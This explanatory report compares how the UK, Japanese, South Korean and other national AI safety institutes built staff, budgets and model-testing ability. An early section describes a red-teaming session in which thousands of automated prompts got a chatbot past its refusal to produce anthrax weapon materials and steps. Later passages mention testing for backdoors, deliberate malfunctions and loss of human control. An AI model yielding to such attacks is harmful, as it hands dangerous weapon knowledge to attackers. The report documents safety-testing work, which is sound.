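# National AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and India: how fast they gained staff, money and testing ability

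## The UK institute and the six bodies that followed it

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tests AI models for those risks, or develops methods for others to test them. Britain founded the first in November 2023. The United States followed within months, and by the end of January 2025 Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had each set up a body with a similar name. Several have since changed their names, including Britain's, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

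The British institute is a laboratory with about 200 staff, its own testing software and priority access to public supercomputers. The six later bodies include units inside research centres, a fund for outside research and small offices that coordinate existing agencies. A government can quickly name a body an AI safety institute, but gaining staff, money and the ability to test models takes longer, and the six countries have done so at very different speeds.

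### What an institute does

The institutes' main work is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The most important models to test are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. One kind of evaluation is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find ways to make it fail or cause harm. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a session that New York Times reporters watched at the British institute. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and the chatbot refused. The experts then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The institute shares such findings with the developer, which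 tries to fix the fault and reports back.

Other evaluations measure what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, but the models could complete it much more quickly. The institute also studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how people might keep control of systems that do not, whether models can copy themselves or carry out AI research unaided, and how far chatbots can shift people's opinions. It gives away much of its testing software, including a general-purpose toolkit called Inspect, so other researchers can run and extend the same tests.

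Governments have two reasons to do this work even though developers have their own safety teams. The first is independence: the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British institute's predecessor, argued that technical tests of dangerous abilities are critical and that a neutral third party has to develop them, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The second is that ministers who must respond to AI need people on hand who understand it, so the institute briefs policymakers and works with Britain's national security agencies as well as publishing research.

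The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a company to fix a fault it finds or to hold a model back. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot judge all of its work. Accounts differ on how much it learns about companies' methods. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to developers' approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created.

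### How Britain built its institute

The UK government committed money before it set up the institute. In April 2023 it announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, Computer Weekly reported. Ministers at first described the taskforce's purpose broadly, as helping the country adopt safe AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year and got the impression that the pace of development surprised even them.

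In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, and gave it an unusual position for a research unit. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce would have the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced models.

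The taskforce initially had almost no one to carry out evaluations. Its host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had roughly 1,500 civil servants. When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher, according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. He had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. By September the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. At the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in capacity and had 150 years of combined experience. By then the taskforce had also signed up 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

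Counting years of experience flatters a team that was still small, but experienced researchers were what the taskforce found scarce. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce named persuading leading researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge, because pay in machine learning had risen sharply and companies also offered prestige and training. Part of the response was to offer better pay and promise researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Staff below the senior leadership can now earn up to £145,000 a year, which is generous for a civil servant. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to take the job, which some call a "tour of duty".

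The recruits came from companies, universities and the intelligence services. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, a later interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest.

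Sunak announced the permanent institute in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, during the first international summit on AI safety. By early 2024, when it published its *Third progress report*, the institute had added 23 researchers since October and begun testing models before their release, less than a year after its first funding was announced. This was fast for a public body, and it depended on a large initial sum, a prime minister's personal interest and a chair with authority to hire, none of which later founders could take for granted.

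In February 2025 a new government gave the institute its present name and focused it more on security, mainly against cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. A minister told the UK Parliament that it would test models wherever they came from, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

### Staff, money and computing power

Published headcounts for the UK institute differ. Some of the most useful come from Japan, whose government is trying to match Britain and so has reason to track the institute's size. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute, put the British staff at more than 200 in September 2025, including 90 experts, with a target of 300. The Japan AI Safety Institute, in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), gave a figure of about 200 for March 2026. Two months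 later, The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees.

The institute probably did not lose half its staff that spring. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has over 100 technical staff, and it lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the newspaper's figure probably covers only technical staff. The best estimate for 2026 is about 200 people, with half or slightly more in technical work, although neither count separates full-time staff from people on loan.

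| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the host department | *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* |
| Early 2024 | 23 | Researchers who had arrived since October 2023, not the whole staff | AI Security Institute |
| September 2025 | Over 200 | All staff, including 90 experts | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| March 2026 | About 200 | All staff | Japan AI Safety Institute |
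| May 2026 | About 100 | "Employees", probably technical staff only | The Star |

The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, backed by longer-term commitments. That is £330,000 for each of its 200 staff, more than twice the top salary below the senior leadership, so a good part of the budget must go on things other than pay. These include grants to outside researchers, for which the institute can mobilise more than £15 million. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute had nearly nine times as much at that spring's exchange rate.

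The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, enough for almost five and a half years at the present rate. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It presented this as a single sum, unlike the £10 million "per year" it promised in the same announcement for studying AI's effect on jobs. Spending the £120 million in one year would nearly triple the institute's funding, while spreading it over four years would add £30 million a year, an increase of a little under half.

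Computing power is the third resource, and the hardest for a small country to copy. Running thousands of attacks against a large model, or studying its inner workings, takes the same specialised chips that AI companies compete for. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This includes the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for British researchers, and a programme to build an exascale machine, one capable of a billion billion calculations a second. The taskforce helped the department and the University of Bristol establish Isambard-AI, one of the supercomputers in the resource. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that the institute shares with many other users, so it should not be counted as part of the institute's budget.

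The institute has served under three prime ministers. Leung became its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and by November two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, led it. On 29 November they wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026) and read from it to a parliamentary committee. In the passages included in the transcript that Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control them.

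The institute also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called the institute "a global asset". After three years of work, the institute has a direct line to the head of government but no finished method for making powerful AI safe that countries imitating it could adopt.

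### The six that followed

Japan was the first of the six to set up an institute. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered it in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, and it opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency for computing skills and security. Some authors group Japan with Britain and the United States in a first wave of institutes. The dates support this, since Japan's Cabinet Office gives February 2024 as the founding month of the American institute too. But when comparing resources, it makes more sense to group Japan with the other five, because all six followed the British example with far smaller budgets than Britain's.

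| Country | Founded | Host or lead organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department |
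| France | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprises |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |

The founding dates closely follow the calendar of international AI summits and meetings. Singapore gave its existing research centre the new role in the same month as the second AI summit, in Seoul. Canada and South Korea launched their institutes within weeks of the first meeting of the international network of institutes, in November 2024. France and India announced theirs days before the Paris summit of February 2025, which the two countries chaired together. Britain already had a team and a budget when it announced its institute. For the others, the founding date often marks an announcement and is a poor guide to when work began. Singapore's centre, for example,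 had already been working on related problems.

The host each government chose is a better guide to what it wanted. A research institute or university centre already employs scientists, so a new unit there can use existing laboratories and expertise, though it must share them. A ministry or security secretariat can convene other agencies but has few people who could test a model. Japan's Cabinet Office has sorted countries roughly along these lines. It says Britain and the United States have brought the ability to evaluate models inside government, while the European Union, with France as the example, works through law and market rules. It describes Singapore, Canada and South Korea as relying on open-source tools and the research community. The scheme is useful, but it leaves out India and groups South Korea's institute, a dedicated unit at a large state laboratory, with Canada's, which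 works largely by funding and commissioning research.

### Three yardsticks

Comparing such different bodies takes measures that mean the same thing in each country. Three will do: staff, budget and testing ability.

Staff means people who work full time for the institute. Secondees, who are on loan from other organisations and may work for the institute only part of the week, count separately. The distinction matters much more in a body of 30 than in one of 200. Japan's institute had a headline staff of 31 in April 2026, but that number includes people who also held posts at its host agency or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Britain's 200 staff are between six and seven times that number, a ratio that probably understates the gap.

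Budget means new money available per year. This means spreading multi-year totals over their years and excluding any grant that the host organisation held before the institute existed. These different kinds of funding are easy to mix up. The Cabinet Office, for example, compares Britain's initial £100 million, which it converts to about ¥20 billion, with ¥380 million from one Japanese supplementary budget, a top-up that the government passes during the financial year. On those figures Britain has about 53 times as much. If the British institute's annual £66 million replaces the initial sum, at the same exchange rate, the ratio falls to about 35.

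Testing ability means what a body can test with its own staff, tools and computing power. It runs in four steps:

1. The body publishes guidance, such as lists of risks to check or instructions for red teaming, and leaves the testing to others.
2. It runs tests with others, sharing the design, the work or the results with partner institutes.
3. It runs its own tests on models that developers have already released.
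4. It tests frontier models before release.

Some steps are harder than others. Moving from guidance to joint tests takes a few capable engineers and willing partners. Independent testing requires a standing team and computing power, because nobody else will fill the gaps. The last step depends on the developer's consent, which money alone cannot secure. Even the British institute, which has reached that step, remains there at the companies' discretion. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

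A publication list can be as misleading as a headcount when judging an institute's testing ability. In September 2025 Japan's institute released an open-source tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful output, and in its status report it describes the tool as its own development. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute contracted the work out to NEC, a Japanese technology company, and others, and published the result under its own name. Businesses can use the tool. But the institute needed a budget and a specification to commission it, and the people who learned how to build it worked for the contractors.

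## Japan: a coordinating office told to match Britain's size

On 19 December 2025 Japan's ruling party and its prime minister both called for the country's AI safety institute to grow towards the size of Britain's. The institute was nearly two years old, had about 30 staff and mostly wrote guides for businesses. The government had already set aside money to begin expanding it, but finding staff has been harder.

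### The case for a British-sized institute

The proposal came from the Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee on AI and web3, which argued that Japan could not both promote AI and manage its risks without a much stronger institute. Japan's Cabinet Office reprinted the proposal the following April in its draft plan for strengthening the institute.

It set two goals. The first was for AI developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would do this at first with help from other public bodies and companies, and later with its own staff and research facilities. It should also sign more cooperation agreements with leading developers, having signed one with Anthropic that October. The second goal was to strengthen the institute's cybersecurity work, because both attackers and defenders were starting to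 use AI.

Britain already tests many of the models that Japan would want to test. The Cabinet Office's plan does not address this overlap directly, but it contains several possible reasons for Japan to do its own testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Japanese, and the plan gives priority to checking Japanese output. The Cabinet Office also wants AI systems checked for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions and attempts to steer people's opinions, and few governments would leave that national security work entirely to an ally. Finally, it wants Japan to lead in writing international rules, which is difficult for a country with little testing experience of its own.

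The subcommittee made five requests of the government:

- Take the British institute as the benchmark for both the number and the quality of staff, and expand quickly from 30 people to 60.
- Have every ministry lend staff to the institute, with several from each ministry that works on digital policy.
- Let the institute hire Japanese and foreign specialists on its own authority, at salaries above civil-service rates.
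- Make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute, with steady operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, so that the institute can employ full-time staff on site.
- Consider hosting an international AI summit in Japan soon.

The requests on pay and funding follow Britain's example closely, but the call for staff from every ministry departs from it. Britain recruited many of its researchers from AI companies and universities, while Japan's ministries would mostly send officials. The subcommittee wanted staff from every ministry because AI now affects all areas of government, so each ministry needs people who understand AI safety and security.

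Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave the instruction at a meeting of the government's AI strategy headquarters the same day. Citing growing anxiety about AI's safety, she told the ministers for AI and for the economy to bring together people from every ministry, industry and universities. She told them to aim for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's, but set no date.

Four days later the cabinet approved Japan's first Basic Plan for AI, in which it promised to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. This was an unusually firm commitment. Members of an expert panel had asked for numerical targets for the public's use of AI and for investment in it, but the government refused because it considered them premature, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

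### Thirty people and seventeen organisations

The institute that had to double in size had about 30 people, and 17 organisations had a stake in its work. Its secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and to the Digital Agency. In a June 2025 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) described itself as a joint effort of five research and technology organisations and 12 ministries and agencies, including those responsible for police, defence, health and agriculture. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews the government's policy on AI safety, and the institute's director chairs a steering committee that assesses its projects.

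The host agency is one of the five research and technology organisations. The others are:

- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT)
- RIKEN, which carries out research across the sciences
- the National Institute of Informatics (NII)
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)

Under partnership agreements, these bodies do joint research with the institute, advise it and help publicise the results. The new office could draw on established scientists without hiring them, but those scientists still worked for other employers and had their own research programmes.

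Many of the secretariat's staff were on loan from government and companies, and its leaders had other jobs. Akiko Murakami, the director, began her career at IBM's research laboratory in Japan and was also chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance group. Kenji Hiramoto, then the secretary general, also ran a centre at the host agency. Part-time leaders can bring experience that a small public body could not otherwise afford, but they have less time to build a laboratory.

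The Japan AI Safety Institute reported about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-time personnel. A week later, the Cabinet Office gave a figure of 31, which included people with posts elsewhere. Fewer than 31 people therefore worked only for the institute, but neither source gives the exact number. In June 2025, the staff formed six teams. The technology team developed evaluation methods and the software needed to apply them, and the security team studied attacks on AI systems. The other four handled planning, evaluation frameworks, international standards and uses of AI in business.

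The budget was also small relative to Britain's. The Japanese Cabinet Office's comparison of the Japanese, British and American institutes lists only one sum for Japan, ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). At the comparison's implied exchange rate of ¥200 to the pound, that is £1.9 million, enough to pay 13 people for a year at the top British salary of £145,000, with almost nothing left for computing power.

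### Guides for companies

With these resources, the institute published its first document in April 2024, a "crosswalk" that shows companies how Japan's AI guidelines for business correspond to the American government's framework for managing AI risk. It published a Japanese translation of the American framework in July. In September it published its two best-known guides, one on evaluation and one on red teaming, and it revised both the following March.

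| Date | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, revised March 2025 | Guide to evaluation perspectives | Suggests which risks to check, who should check them and when |
| September 2024, revised March 2025 | Guide to red teaming methodology | Explains how to plan and carry out a simulated attack and act on the results |
| March 2025 | *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* | Summarises attacks described in academic papers and other publications |
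| September 2025 | Open-source evaluation tool | Turns the two guides into tests that a company can run |
| December 2025 | Data quality guidebook, version 1.01 | Helps organisations check the data they give to AI systems |
| January 2026 | Approach book on AI incidents | Sets out a framework for responding when an AI system causes harm |
| March 2026 | Guides for chief AI officers | Help companies set up a senior post to oversee their use of AI |

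Most of this work serves companies that build or use AI products, and little of it concerns the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. The guides for chief AI officers, for example, cover job descriptions, procurement and the return on investment in AI. The British institute's work, by contrast, includes anthrax and simulated attacks on corporate networks.

The difference comes partly from what Japan asked the institute to do. The Japan AI Safety Institute uses a broad definition of AI safety that includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. In the Cabinet Office's plan, its purpose is to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A clear guide that thousands of companies can follow may serve that purpose better than a secret report on one frontier model, but writing such a guide does little to prepare the institute to evaluate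 a frontier model itself.

The evaluation tool brought the institute closer to testing. Companies had found the guides hard to apply because turning general advice into specific test questions took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. The tool provides ready-made tests, along with the source code and data so that companies can adapt them. In October 2025 the institute formed a task force with about ten companies to suggest improvements, and about 100 people attended a public meeting on the tool in February 2026.

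The staff also had some practical experience. When they revised the red teaming guide, they added detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype AI system. The institute also takes part in the international network's joint tests. Both activities involve technical work, but neither is equivalent to having a standing team that can test newly released models.

### The Cabinet Office's assessment

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office concluded on the last page of its draft plan that the institute lacked the researchers, resources and organisation to do what its counterparts in leading countries did, and that it could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It noted that other institutes had dedicated test facilities and computing power and were evaluating frontier models before release.

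The Cabinet Office also found that the partnerships were not working as intended. Japan's national research institutes had expertise in AI safety, but the AI safety institute had been unable to direct their work and only used what they produced. For example, NII had created datasets for making the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate, and the safety institute supplied them to other countries under its own name. More recently, the safety institute had started paying private companies for technical work, including the evaluation tool.

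The institute was also not testing AI systems for security risks such as deliberate malfunctions, attempts to influence what people think, or backdoors. The Cabinet Office attributed all these failings to a shortage of staff and money, which had left the institute producing only AI safety guides for companies.

This assessment warrants some caution. The Cabinet Office leads the council that oversees the institute, so it shares responsibility for the results. It was also arguing for a larger institute in which it would have more say, and a bleak account helped its case. "Only guides" is an exaggeration, given the red-teaming trial and the joint tests.

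*Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an OECD analyst's entry in the organisation's catalogue of AI policies, describes the institute more favourably, listing "conducting model evaluation studies" among its activities. But the entry names no study or model, while the Cabinet Office gives specific examples of work that others did. In its March 2026 status report, the institute itself described in-house evaluation as a plan, saying it would "start building an evaluation environment" and then test whether people could misuse frontier models. The Cabinet Office was right on the central point, that the institute had no independent testing programme after two years.

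The institute gave a different account of the causes. It said that AI specialists were scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions made them harder to recruit. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules and computer systems for handling information. Its governance had so many layers that it struggled to respond quickly and flexibly. It contrasted this with Britain, where one ministry makes both policy and technical decisions. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and other ministries set the policy, and the institute carries out their directions.

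These problems would hamper a testing team even if it had plenty of money. Tests of dangerous abilities produce sensitive results, which staff need to share with one another and with the developer. That is hard to do quickly if staff answer to several employers with different security rules. A larger budget could pay for more contractors, computers and temporary staff, but it could not by itself raise a legal limit on salaries or remove a layer of approval.

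The ruling party addressed both explanations in its proposal, asking for higher pay and more hiring authority as well as more money. Its plan to give the Cabinet Office joint responsibility is harder to judge. The Cabinet Office is in charge of national AI policy and could offer stronger political support and a second source of regular funding. But two ministries already oversee the host agency, and a third overseer could add to the delays the institute complained about.

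### What ¥8.8 billion buys

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times the sum in the previous year's. Japan's Cabinet Office said that the money would enable the institute to develop its own evaluation tools and to analyse the AI that Japan uses for both safety and security. It listed four main uses:

- Methods for evaluating AI, mainly for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, which the institute would offer to companies and others.
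- Safety guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and tools for checking whether AI behaves appropriately.
- A contract with AIST for research, guidelines and work towards international standards on robots that work alongside people.
- A study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and AI-controlled machines before release, including steps towards a dedicated test facility.

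Two of these continue the institute's existing work of writing guidelines and supplying companies with tools, with more money and newer technology. The robotics money goes to a partner organisation. Testing frontier models before release was the first of the ruling party's goals, but towards that goal this budget pays only for a study and early work on a test facility. This order is sensible, because the institute needs a test facility before it can examine the most capable models. It also means the ¥8.8 billion did not immediately give Japan what Britain has.

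At ¥200 to the pound, the sum is £44 million, two-thirds of the British institute's annual budget. South Korean figures give almost the same proportion. The office of Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of South Korea's parliamentary science committee, put Japan's budget at more than 80 billion won and Britain's at about 121.6 billion (김 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*).

 

Both comparisons are between a one-off Japanese sum and regular British funding. If the institute spread the ¥8.8 billion over fiscal years 2026 to 2028, it would have about £15 million a year, a little over a fifth of the British figure.

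The budget was also far larger than the existing staff could spend on their own work. It came to about £1.4 million for each of the 31 people on the April list, more than four times the British figure of £330,000. With 60 staff, it would still be more than £700,000 each. The institute therefore has to spend heavily on equipment and outside contracts, and contractors were already doing much of its technical work. The money will build testing ability only if the institute also hires people who can run the new facilities and understand what the contractors deliver.

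### From 30 to 60, and then to 100

The Cabinet Office planned to reach 60 by hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers, and by borrowing officials. From mid-February 2026 it asked ministries for staff who could start between April and July and stay for one or two years. The provisional total was 13, mostly junior and mid-ranking officials, with these duties:

| Secondees | Work |
|---|---|
| 5 | Safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification |
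| 3 | Planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and outside relations |
| 3 | AI security and national security |
| 1 | Cooperation with foreign institutes |
| 1 | Surveys of how people develop and use AI, including improper uses |

At most three of these posts are close to model testing. The others would relieve the technical staff of administration and help with guidelines, but would not add evaluators. If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and still need 16 more to reach 60. Those 16 would have to include most of the new engineers, whom the institute finds hardest to recruit. The short terms are also a weakness, because an official who arrived in July 2026 for two years would leave in July 2028 with whatever they had learned.

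Japan's Cabinet Office planned for the institute to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 in fiscal 2028, but gave no date for Takaichi's target of 200. At that rate of 20 extra people a year, the institute would reach 200 in fiscal 2033. Britain went from one frontier AI researcher to more than 200 staff in a little over two years.

| Date | Staff | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 30 | Reported | Asia News Network |
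| March 2026 | About 30 | Reported, including part-time staff | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| April 2026 | 31 | Reported, including people with other posts | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | 31 | Reported, possibly repeating the April count | 김 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 60 | Target | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal 2028 | 100 | Target | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's goal | Japan's Cabinet Office |

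The Cabinet Office may not think Japan needs 200 people in a single institute. It described a "Japanese model" in which companies and researchers help create the tests, while the government keeps the ability to use them and bases policy on the results. If the partners do much of the development, 100 staff could achieve more than they could alone. But the model requires the institute to direct its partners, and the Cabinet Office had just said the institute could not do that.

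Officials spent March 2026 consulting the partners and an expert working group about this. Some wanted the institute to set priorities that matched its resources and timetable. Others stressed preserving the variety of research at the partner bodies, or asked for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly. In response, the Cabinet Office proposed mapping the partners' existing work and having the institute look for gaps. It also proposed creating posts that would advance researchers' careers and using Japan's security-clearance system to protect sensitive information.

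The timetable for testing is as gradual as the one for staff. The institute is to first build an evaluation environment and then carry out evaluations, including tests of whether AI can help people make chemical and biological weapons. The same roadmap, which ends in fiscal 2028, marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). On the Cabinet Office's assumptions, Japan's institute would be half the current size of Britain's when such systems arrive.

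### The second half of 2026

AI developed faster than the government had planned for. The government began revising its Basic Plan after only about six months, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft revision, released in June, put more emphasis on working with foreign agencies and AI developers.

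The institute also reorganised. A presentation dated 1 July (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) shows three teams instead of six: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Evaluation had not previously had a named team, but security had. Suguru Nishimura had become secretary general, and Satoshi Sekine had joined Hiramoto as a deputy director. Murakami was still working at Sompo while serving as director. The presentation gives no headcount, so it is evidence of changed priorities but not of a larger technical staff.

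The only later staff figure comes from Lee's office in South Korea, which reported in September that the institute had 31 people and planned to have 60 that year and 200 in the long run. The September figure matches April's and may just repeat it, so it is weak evidence that recruitment had stalled. The institute has until the end of March 2027 to reach 60.

In April the Cabinet Office said it could not take joint responsibility for the institute without a change in the law, and promised to study the matter, along with stable funding, that spring. The institute's legal position had not changed by July, when its presentation still placed the secretariat inside the host agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The fiscal 2027 budget also matters, because engineers are more likely to leave secure jobs for an institute with a regular grant than for one that depends on a top-up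 each winter.

Demand for the institute's skills is likely to grow. In November a Cabinet Office working group proposed requiring providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report to the government, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Officials would need technical help to judge those reports.

Some of that help may come from the partners. On 14 October NICT announced that it was working with Preferred Networks, an AI company, and Sakura Internet, a cloud-computing company, to launch a new evaluation platform. 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) reported that the platform will automatically and repeatedly test generative AI with borderline questions, and that the three organisations hope to have it running in the next fiscal year. Japan may therefore gain testing ability faster than its AI safety institute does.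 To benefit, the institute will need enough authority to influence what the platform tests and staff who can use it themselves.

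## South Korea: an institute with a legal mandate and few evaluators

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for the country's AI safety institute and lists its tasks. By April 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 AI models, while its Japanese counterpart had no testing programme of its own. But in September only six of the Korean institute's staff tested models, and its budget for the year was about a ninth of the sum Japan had set aside.

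### A partner for Korean companies

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Kim Myung-joo, its first and current director, told reporters that day that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that Kim promised in a speech at the opening to help Korean AI companies minimise the risks that hold them back in world markets.

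A Korean company selling AI products abroad has to meet other countries' rules and reassure foreign customers. If Korea helps to write the international standards and can test against them at home, the company can fix faults before a foreign regulator finds them. Kim therefore wanted the institute to join the standards talks, and hoped that the AI Basic Act, which parliament had not yet passed, would be compatible with the European Union's AI Act. On the opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around the institute. Kim said they would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles.

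Britain started from a different concern, that companies were checking the safety of their own products. The two views often lead to the same test, because a company that wants to sell a safe product also wants to know its faults. But an institute that checks companies on the public's behalf has a reason to publish a bad result, while one that helps companies compete has a reason to keep it private. The Korean institute published very little in its first year and a half.

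Kim has since widened the aim. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), an interview before the institute's second anniversary, Kim warned that AI agents carrying out other people's tasks could harm people who had never used AI, and said that citizens needed somewhere to take such problems. The institute plans to open a reporting portal in early 2027 at the earliest. On 12 November, the institute and the science ministry also launched a group of 80 volunteers who look for AI errors and dangerous behaviour. The institute checks their findings and shares them with the companies concerned.

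Kim still wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market. Kim also says that domestic testing must not become an extra burden on companies.

### A unit inside a state laboratory

The Ministry of Science and ICT put the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Officials had first visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes. The ministry presented its plan on 18 October 2024, and Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described three divisions:

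- Policy, which studies AI safety rules and how Korea should respond to international norms.
- Evaluation, which defines risks and tests AI systems for them.
- Technology, which develops defences against risks such as deepfakes.

Because ETRI already employed researchers, the ministry could open the institute there 40 days after presenting the plan, without waiting for a law or a recruitment round. The laboratory also suited the technology division, because ETRI's scientists could begin the work on deepfakes that the government had already budgeted for in 2025. ETRI has no regulatory powers, so choosing it as host was consistent with Kim's promise to companies.

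The arrangement also makes the institute less independent. The science ministry oversees ETRI and runs a national project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The institute does the safety evaluations for that project, so its evaluators judge models that their own ministry is promoting. British evaluators also work inside a ministry, but they mostly test models from American companies.

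### From eight people to six evaluators

The ministry planned to open the institute with ten people from ETRI and some staff seconded from elsewhere, and to create about 20 new posts from 2025. On opening day, ETRI had lent eight people. Kim expected 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Britain's institute then had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year. Asia Business Daily was already describing a shortage of people as a limitation of the ETRI arrangement.

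| Date | People | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10 from ETRI at opening, plus secondees; about 20 new posts later | Plan |
| November 2024 | 8 from ETRI | Reported |
| January 2025 | 18 | Target |
| No date | About 30 | Target |
| September 2026 | 7 in the evaluation office, of whom 6 test models | Reported |

The science ministry and the institute submitted the data in the last row to Lee Jeong-heon, the member of parliament whose office also compared the Japanese and British budgets. 김 reported the data on 28 September 2026. The evaluation office had seven people. One worked on law and norms, and the other six ran AI models themselves to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks, whether they gave out dangerous biological information, and whether an attacker could get round their safeguards.

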